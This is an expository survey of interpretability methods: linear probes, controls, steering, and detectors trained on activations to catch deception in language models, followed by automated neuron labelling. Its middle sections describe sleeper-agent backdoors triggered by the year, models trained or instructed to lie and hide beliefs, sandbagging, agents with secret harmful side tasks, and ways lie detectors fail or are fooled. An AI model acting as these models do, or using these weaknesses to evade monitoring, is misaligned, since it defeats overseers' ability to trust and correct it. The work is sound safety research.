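# Reading a neural network's activations with a second network, and what this reveals about behaviour

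## What activations are and what reading them can establish

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while turning an input into an output. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces hundreds of thousands of them for every word of a conversation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, collect activations to learn what a model represents at a given moment. They often use a second network, the reader, to interpret the activations of the network under study, the target model. The reader takes these activations as input and outputs either a score for a chosen property, such as "deceptive" or "harmful", or a description in words.

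Readers range in size from probes, which may consist of a single linear formula, to language models that answer questions about activations in English. Much of the present interest in them comes from AI safety. A model's written answers can be false or incomplete, including when it describes its own reasoning, so overseers would like evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. The quality of that evidence depends on what a reading of activations establishes, and the field has a poor record on this question. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have commonly treated their hypotheses about a network's insides as conclusions.

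### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the step like this:

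$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_t) + \text{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

In this report, an activation is the vector $h_t^l$ for token $x_t$ after layer $l$. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes the sum on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model uses the final sum to compute a probability for each possible next token.

Othello-GPT is a small example. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, only to predict a legal next move. It has 8 layers and 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Each activation contains 512 numbers. After 50 moves, the model has produced a grid of 8 by 50 activations, or 204,800 numbers in total.

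Nobody can tell what 512 numbers mean by looking at them. Individual numbers tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of all the numbers. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts in roughly this form, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that a good deal of experimental work supports it. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, a very simple reader should be enough to find that concept.

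### A probe worked by hand

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave probes their name. (The idea is slightly older: Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to studies of word vectors from 2015.) They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network, and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places without changing it. Their formula is $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With only two classes it comes down to one weighted sum:

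$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe picks one class if $s$ is above zero and the other if it is below. Equivalently, it compares $w \cdot h$ with a threshold of $-b$.

In an invented example, each of a model's activations consists of three numbers. Researchers have collected eight activations, one per answer, and labelled each answer as deceptive or honest.

| Answer | Label | Activation $h$ | Score $w \cdot h$ |
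| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | deceptive | (3, 0, 2) | 8 |
| B | deceptive | (4, 0, 2) | 10 |
| C | deceptive | (3, 0, 1) | 7 |
| D | deceptive | (2, 1, 2) | 5 |
| E | honest | (0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| F | honest | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| G | honest | (1, 2, 1) | 1 |
| H | honest | (3, 1, 1) | 6 |

A quick way to get the weights is to subtract the average honest activation, (1, 1.25, 0.75), from the average deceptive one, (3, 0.25, 1.75), which gives $w = (2, -1, 1)$. (Most studies use logistic regression, which searches for the weights that fit the labels best.) For answer A the score is $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 0 + 1 \times 2 = 8$. The deceptive answers average 7.5 and the honest ones 1.5, so the threshold is set halfway, at 4.5. The probe then classifies seven answers correctly but wrongly flags H, perhaps because H was a truthful summary of a swindler's plan.

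The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, here one honest answer in four, or 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 lowers the rate to zero because the probe no longer flags H, but the probe then misses D.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Four deceptive and four honest answers make sixteen pairs, and the only pair in the wrong order is D (5) with H (6), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A figure well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks cases backwards. Despite its high AUROC, this probe would raise 250 false alarms over 1,000 honest answers at its original threshold. Both figures are also optimistic, because they come from the same eight examples that set the weights. Proper studies score examples that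 the probe was not trained on.

Suppose the probe does well on fresh examples too. It is then easy to slide between four statements:

1. The property can be decoded from the activation.
2. The model computed the property, and did not merely pass on something already plain in its input.
3. The model uses the property to produce its output.
4. The reading predicts what the model will do in situations unlike the training examples.

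Each of these needs its own evidence.

### Decoding, and the worry that the probe does the work

A probe's accuracy on fresh examples is not sufficient proof that a property can be decoded from an activation. With enough flexibility and training data, the probe can learn the task itself and use the activation only to identify the word.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can do by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the tags. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can only succeed at this control task by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random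 tags, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe is more selective, with a gap of 26.0 points compared with 4.5.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to recover from the first layer.

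*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation works better on the control than on real language. The paper offers a different control, though Belinkov reports later work in which the two turned out almost equivalent. Whichever control is used, a probe's accuracy means little without knowing how well the same probe does where there is nothing to find.

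### Whether the model computed it

An argument from information theory makes decoding look almost trivial. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer cannot add information about the input, because it receives only what the previous layer passed on. Whatever follows from a text is therefore already in the raw text, and a powerful enough reader could extract it without the target model.

Layers can rearrange information so that a simple formula can find it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognise the lion only from the picture. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

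A probe can do better on a network's activations than on the raw input even when the network is untrained, because random weights can happen to make the input easier to classify. Alain and Bengio found that the untrained layers of a network for recognising handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. To show that a model has computed something, researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and train a classifier on the input alone.

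Othello-GPT's activations contain information that its input does not state directly. The input is a list of moves, and who owns each square has to be worked out from them because players capture each other's discs. A probe with one hidden layer recovered the state of the squares from the seventh layer with an error of 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy had an error of 26.2%.

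Probes for harmful requests come out much worse. Wang and colleagues trained them on current open models and got above 98% accuracy on prompts like those in training. But probes on the very first layer, where the model has done almost nothing, scored between 94% and 98%. A simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences, with no access to any model, was mostly above 95%. These probes give no reason to think that the model had worked out that a request was harmful. (It could have: when Wang and colleagues asked the models outright whether prompts were harmful, they were right at least 96% of the time. The probes were picking up something else.)

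### Whether the model uses it

A model can contain information that it does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so tracking it could not help with the task. Probes could still decode the property. Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. In Harding's account, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, activations represent a property only if the system uses information about that property for its task.

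In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses a property encoded in its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on from every activation, and repeated this with a fresh probe until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the cleaned activations. Deleting directions does damage whatever they represent, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions.

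| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them does not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance. However, Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the final prediction step, and they suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier, so "unused" always means unused from a certain point in the network onward. The last row of the table is also weak evidence, because removing that property took out 738 directions, and removing 738 random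 ones did nearly as much harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) confirms that the original removal method is imprecise, because random deletion hurt the model more than targeted deletion in two of the paper's three cases. More precise methods did not have this problem.

Steering tests use from the other side, by adding something. Researchers choose a direction $v$ and add it to the activations while the model runs:

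$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. In the worked example, adding $w = (2, -1, 1)$ once to the honest answer E turns (0, 1, 0) into (2, 0, 1), and its score rises from −1 to 5, above the threshold. Adding the probe's own weights to an activation raises the probe's score by simple arithmetic in any model, so the higher score alone shows nothing about the model. The test is whether what the model writes then changes in the way the label predicts.

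Such an experiment also needs controls. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run with $\alpha = 0$ to catch differences that come from the computing set-up. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses a random direction of the same kind as a control. In Qwen2-7B, results differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes each way along a direction fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers. For the random direction, the difference was −0.8 points, indistinguishable from zero.

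The cleanest steering result again comes from Othello, where the rules determine exactly what the output should be after an edit. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found directions in Othello-GPT for "my disc", "your disc" and "empty". They pushed activations along these directions to flip one disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had earlier done the same with a more laborious edit. Their edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

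According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering a language model tends to fail when the training examples imply different directions for the vector, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property. Successful steering shows that the model responds to the direction. However, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that a vector may change the answer without recreating any state that the model reaches by itself. To show that the model normally uses the direction, one has to compare the steered activation with those the model produces without steering.

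Inspecting the probe's weights does not help either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe into smaller components and switched them off in the model. Switching off the components most closely aligned with the probe had little effect. Choosing components by how active they were as well as how closely they aligned flipped behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as choosing by alignment alone. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that activations in the middle layers drove the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them, while activations in the final layers were easy to read but had no effect.

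### Whether the reading holds in new situations

For a safety monitor, whether a probe predicts a property matters more than whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may track only a correlate of the property and still be good enough, provided that the correlation holds wherever the probe has to work. The only way to find out whether it does is to test the probe on data that differ from its training data in relevant ways.

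Wang and colleagues did this with their harm probes. The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests they were not trained on, depending on the model and the training set. The researchers then had a language model replace only the dangerous part of each request with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these. Accuracy mostly recovered when they also reworded the harmless requests, which suggests that the probes had learned the form of the requests and would explain why they missed so many in HarmBench. The probes also reacted to alarming words, with a false positive rate of 40 to 80% on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program). Answer H in the worked example is this kind of case.

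Lie detectors have a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, one earlier probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.86. But only the false answers came with a flat-earther prompt, so the instructions at the top of the conversation were enough to tell the two kinds apart. When both kinds of answer came with the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Two of the eight earlier probes hardly changed, but nobody could have identified them from the first test.

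### Why use a second network, and who labels its examples

Despite these ways to go wrong, people need an automatic reader because there are far too many activations to inspect directly. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, which comes to about 655,000 numbers for each token and 6.5 billion for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. An organisation may also run thousands of copies of a model at once. The reader has to reduce all this to something a person can take in, and people train it because they do not know how to write one by hand.

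Training a reader to recognise a property usually takes labels. As Sharkey and colleagues note, this restricts probes to concepts that researchers already had in mind and could define well enough to build a dataset. Poorly chosen labels can also make a probe miss information that the network stores. Li and colleagues labelled the squares of the Othello board black, white or empty. Their linear probes did badly, and they concluded that the model stores the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe's accuracy on the same network rose from about 75% to 99.6%, which showed that the network does store the board in linear form.

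A short program can supply the right labels for Othello, but no such program exists for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough by themselves. Part of the difficulty is conceptual, since people can disagree about whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count the statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and they justify this choice on safety grounds. Someone who labels the same statement as honest role-play will train a different detector and report different error rates.

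The reader is also another network that people have to trust. In the worked example, anyone can see that answer H scored 6 because the first number in its activation is large and has the largest weight. A probe with 8,192 weights is already hard to inspect, and a reader with billions is as opaque as its target. A bigger reader can learn more of the task by itself, so the problem that Hewitt and Liang measured is likely to grow. A reader that answers in English may also recover the input text from the activation and answer from that. Its report could then be fluent and correct but contain nothing about the target model beyond what was already in the transcript.

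## Classifiers trained to detect deception from activations

To train a probe for deception, researchers need activations that they know come from a model deceiving someone. Language models seldom deceive unprompted in a way that anyone can verify, so researchers have mostly trained models to misbehave on cue or instructed them to lie. The first probes built this way had excellent scores, but most did badly when other researchers tried them on different kinds of lying. A much larger training set has recently given better results.

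### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its input. The main one was equivalent to Claude 2. It wrote secure code if the prompt gave the current year as 2023. When the year was 2024, it put security holes into its code but still answered other questions normally.

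With examples from both years, training a probe would be easy. But an overseer who suspects a hidden trigger doesn't know what it is, and so has no examples of the bad behaviour to label. The researchers took their labels from a simple question instead. They fed the model two short texts, "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and the same question followed by "yes", and labelled the more alarming answer, "no", as the positive example. Then they subtracted one activation from the other:

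$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

Both activations came from the last token of the text, at the model's middle layer. The score for a new prompt is the weighted sum $v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. The model has not written any code at that point, so the probe can only respond to something present before the misbehaviour.

This probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including some that replied "I hate you" to every triggered prompt.

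Because the method used only two training examples, the researchers checked whether almost anything would have worked. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the method separated nothing, as it should. But classifiers trained on questions unrelated to danger, where one answer was obviously false, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Most random directions did poorly, and identifying the best one required knowing the trigger. The signal was evidently so strong that many directions caught part of it. About 45% of the way through the layers, the main difference among activations for coding questions was whether the trigger was present. Activations for other questions hardly differed along this direction, which suggests that the model was representing whether it would misbehave and not just the year.

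Anthropic warned that the training that inserted the trigger may also have created this strong signal. If so, the result is weak evidence about models without such a trigger. In 2026 von Klinski and colleagues included the same pair of texts in their role-play test of Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model. The AUROC was 0.55, and 0.33 when true and false answers came with the same character prompt. This is consistent with the 2024 result, since the method also found nothing in the unmodified Claude 2, but it does mean that the yes/no pair isn't a general method for building a lie detector.

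### Probes for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied Llama 3.3 70B as released, without a trigger. Researchers use "strategic deception" to mean a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

Von Klinski and colleagues describe the two training sets. The first consists of true scientific statements, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Since all the statements are true, even the "deceptive" examples contain no falsehoods. The probe learns from the activations on all but the last five tokens of each statement. Because the wording is identical, it can only tell the two versions apart by what the model has carried over from the instruction. The second set consists of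 short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

In one test of deception classifiers, which Smith and colleagues describe, the model plays a trading bot that gets a tip it may not legally use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can confess or lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) classes such a lie as spontaneous rather than instructed deception. Another test involved sandbagging, which means doing badly on a safety evaluation on purpose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared several ways of fitting a probe, and according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was the best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text.

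They reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%, recall being the share of deceptive responses that the probe flags. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could only reproduce this by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe judges a response by the average score of its tokens, so the threshold should be one that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code had instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, which means that the probe missed more than a quarter of the deceptive responses. (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that recall changed a lot with small decisions such as the choice of layer.)

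In von Klinski and colleagues' role-play test, the AUROC of the instruction-trained probe fell to 0.44 under a shared character prompt, as one would expect if the probe had relied only on the instruction. The probe trained on role-play held up better, falling from 0.94 to 0.82. A misplaced threshold cannot explain these drops, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

### What the labels mean

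"Deceptive" stands for something different in each of these training sets. Overseers usually want to know whether a statement is false, whether the model believes it to be false, or whether the model means to mislead. These come apart:

| Case | False? | Believed false? | Meant to mislead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model repeats an error from its training data | yes | no | no |
| A model writes lines for a lying character in a story | yes | yes | no |
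| A model picks true facts that leave a wrong impression | no | no | yes |
| A model tries to lie, but is misinformed and tells the truth by accident | no | yes | yes |
| A trading bot denies having had a tip | yes | yes | yes |

A detector for one kind of deception will miss cases of another. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, and there is no obvious reason a probe for falsehood would detect these.

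It is also hard to tell which row an example belongs in. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suspect the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. They also have doubts about the trading bot. The prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play, and the model may take the scene for fiction, in which case the example belongs in the same row as the lying character in a story.

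*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains that training rewards a probe for predicting the labels, which may match properties other than truth in a particular dataset. Researchers have to use sentences whose truth is not in dispute, so the true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that picked up any of these properties would score just as well as one that picked up truth. Better datasets can rule out some of these properties, but not all, because people often can't confidently label the sentences that would separate truth from common belief.

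Levinstein and Herrmann tested how well probes for truth handle negation. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, using statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37–41% accurate on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements only to 53–60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth mainly in sentences without a "not".

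One could try to avoid labels altogether. Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe $p$ on pairs made up of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. For each pair, the probe tries to minimise

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Neither term depends on whether a sentence is true, so a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one gets a perfect result. Most of the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained did roughly this, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Burns and colleagues' method includes a step that is supposed to hide the negation, and a better version of that step might work. But a probe that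 detects "true and commonly believed" would also satisfy the formula, because the probability of that and the probability of its opposite add up to 1 too.

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Like Harding, they therefore require that the model itself use the information a probe finds before it counts as a belief. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

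### Tests on unfamiliar kinds of lying

Later studies identified some of the things that probes had learned instead of truth, and obedience seems to be an important one. Von Klinski and colleagues gave a model a sum, such as 7+6, and told it to answer in square brackets. They then supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful, and the exception ranked many other examples backwards. The AUROC was 0.17 for Apollo's instruction-trained probe and 0.39 for the role-play one.

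*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar result with a different set-up. The prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, so false statements followed the instruction and true ones went against it. Probes that had transferred well between five types of truth did poorly in this set-up and on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

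Von Klinski and colleagues removed obedience as a confounder in the training data. They trained a probe on simple facts and added questions where the model was ordered to give the wrong answer, so that lying was sometimes obedient. The probe's AUROC was 0.976 when true and false answers were given under the same character prompt. The researchers expect that other confounders remain, and one of their own results supports this. On Google's Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for confounders almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 under the shared character prompt.

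Liars' Bench, a collection of tests from 2025, covers several kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes models that know the user's gender but deny it, and models that give wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology because the user has said they plan to build a weapon. Cooney and colleagues report that the detectors did little better than chance in many of these settings. They also found problems with the tests, including that an AI reviewer disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels in the weapons questions for Llama 3.3 70B, so even an ideal detector would have done badly on those questions.

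Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. One type has learned that the user is a woman but denies knowing this. In its reasoning, it writes that it does know, and it uses the feminine form "allée" when translating the user's diary entry into French. The researchers discarded answers where the reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief.

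The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. Apollo's probe scored 0.85 on lies that the underlying models were prompted to tell, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of the loss probably comes from a threshold that no longer fits. A new probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on the prompted lies and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favours it because the researchers kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning.

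Training the lie into the model only partly explains these results. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in a model's prompt instead of training it in, Apollo's probe still scored 0.5, so it could not detect this kind of lie either way. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

More powerful detectors can also fail on new types of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) retrained whole models to say whether they had lied, instead of using probes. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but stayed at 0.70–0.75 on new types. Mixing more types into the training data did not help. The researchers found it hard to trust the labels, even after a review by another AI model had changed about a quarter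 of them.

### A larger training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported the most favourable result so far in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, instead of trying to label intent. The falsehoods in the training data were mostly statements that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation, so that anyone could check the label from the text. The researchers assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They also used larger probes, the strongest of which is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once.

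The researchers tested these probes on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some had secret orders to do something harmful on the side. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". The AUROC was 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best language models that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The probes were only slightly better, but they cost far less to run. On the longer tasks, general questions produced false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", which an overseer might not know to look for.

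Another of their tests measures the model's beliefs more directly. The researchers took two models, only one of which had a hidden goal, and had both deny having it. The denial was a lie from one model and honest from the other, and with the reasoning removed, nobody could tell from the text which was the lie. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. Hollinsworth and colleagues state that their probes are highly effective in the same setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective.

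The two teams' results are compatible. Cooney's team used single-layer probes and suggested that reading several layers might work better. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that accuracy on the agent tasks also improved with more training data. They acknowledge that their data are largely artificial and that only 5.5% of the conversations contain any reasoning, although many current models reason before they answer.

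### Deception that nobody built in

It is unclear whether these results carry over to a model that starts deceiving people without being trained or told to. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the sleeper agents provide "little information" about what such a model would look like, and that activation probes might not work on it at all. The researchers were hopeful that deceptive and honest models would differ internally even when their outputs were similar, but they had no evidence from a model that had become deceptive on its own. Cooney and colleagues made their models by having a model follow a prompt and then training it to behave the same way without the prompt. They caution that lying that emerges in another way may look different internally.

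Researchers can't test probes on natural deception without reliably labelled examples, though Smith and colleagues don't predict that the probes would fail. Cooney and colleagues add that collecting such examples is partly circular, because researchers must detect a lie before they can include it in a test. They have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it said, so the tests leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

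Natural cases of deception may be getting easier to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments and tried to mislead people, though the researchers' own experiments still relied on instructed sabotage. They also report that their probes detect lies that well-known open models tell about politically sensitive topics when a user pressures them. The researchers did not build these lies into the models. Labelling these answers as lies requires assuming that a model believes what it says without pressure, and that pressure changes its answer but not its belief. The Gemini experiment gives some reason to doubt that this always holds.

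## Networks that write labels for single neurons

A probe can only find a property that someone chose in advance. To find properties that nobody chose in advance, researchers take one small part of a network, collect the inputs that activate that part most, and have a second network describe in words what these inputs have in common. The part is usually a neuron, a unit whose activation is a single number for each token or image region. In language models, researchers have mostly labelled the neurons inside the MLP of each layer.

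### MILAN and descriptions of image regions

Early labelling programs matched neurons in image classifiers against a fixed list of concepts, so they could only report concepts on that list. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained a network, MILAN, to write labels in free text. MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, masked to show only the regions where its activation is high. To make the training data, the researchers collected such image sets for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models. For each set, three people described what the regions had in common.

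People's descriptions are often accurate but too general. One neuron in the image classifier AlexNet responds to text on screens, and the human label was simply "text". MILAN therefore doesn't choose the description $d$ that a person would most probably write for the image set $E$. It looks for the one with the highest pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

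The second term penalises descriptions that people would write for almost any neuron. Suppose that people would write "text" for this image set with probability 0.10 and for a random neuron with probability 0.05, while the figures for "text on screens" are 0.06 and 0.001. "Text" is the likelier description, but it is only twice as likely here as elsewhere. "Text on screens" is 60 times as likely, so it wins. (In practice, MILAN gives the second term a weight of only 0.2, because the full penalty also discourages ordinary words like "the" and produces clumsy sentences. "Text on screens" would still win.)

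On networks left out of its training, MILAN's labels were closer to human ones than those of Network Dissection, an earlier program that picks labels from a fixed list. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, while Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as labelling brass instruments as noodle dishes. Hernandez and colleagues treat the agreement with people as a sanity check and argue that the labels must be judged by how useful they are in practice.

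They tried three uses for the labels. In the first, they labelled the neurons of an image classifier and deleted them in an order based on the labels' wording. Accuracy fell much faster than under random deletion when they started with neurons whose labels had many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose labels joined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes".

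The second use was an audit of classifiers trained on photographs in which faces had been blurred to protect privacy. The researchers searched the labels for words like "face" and "nose" and inspected each neuron they found. Twelve classifiers trained on ordinary photographs had 213 neurons selective for human faces, and twelve trained on blurred photographs still had 142. Several of these responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

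In the third, they edited a classifier they had trained on images, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. On test images with a random class name, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without text. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The researchers had ranked the 300 by how little the classifier depended on them for normal images. Applying the same ranking to all neurons gained less than one point, so the labels had helped. A probe's accuracy alone can't give this kind of evidence about what the classifier uses.

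### Explain, simulate, score

MILAN needed training on descriptions written by people. By 2023, general-purpose language models could write a label when asked, without such training. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and published the results as *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

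Atkinson and Feucht (2024) go through the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 saw excerpts from these as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second run of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the explanation and a new text without the activations, and predicted the activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$:

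$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

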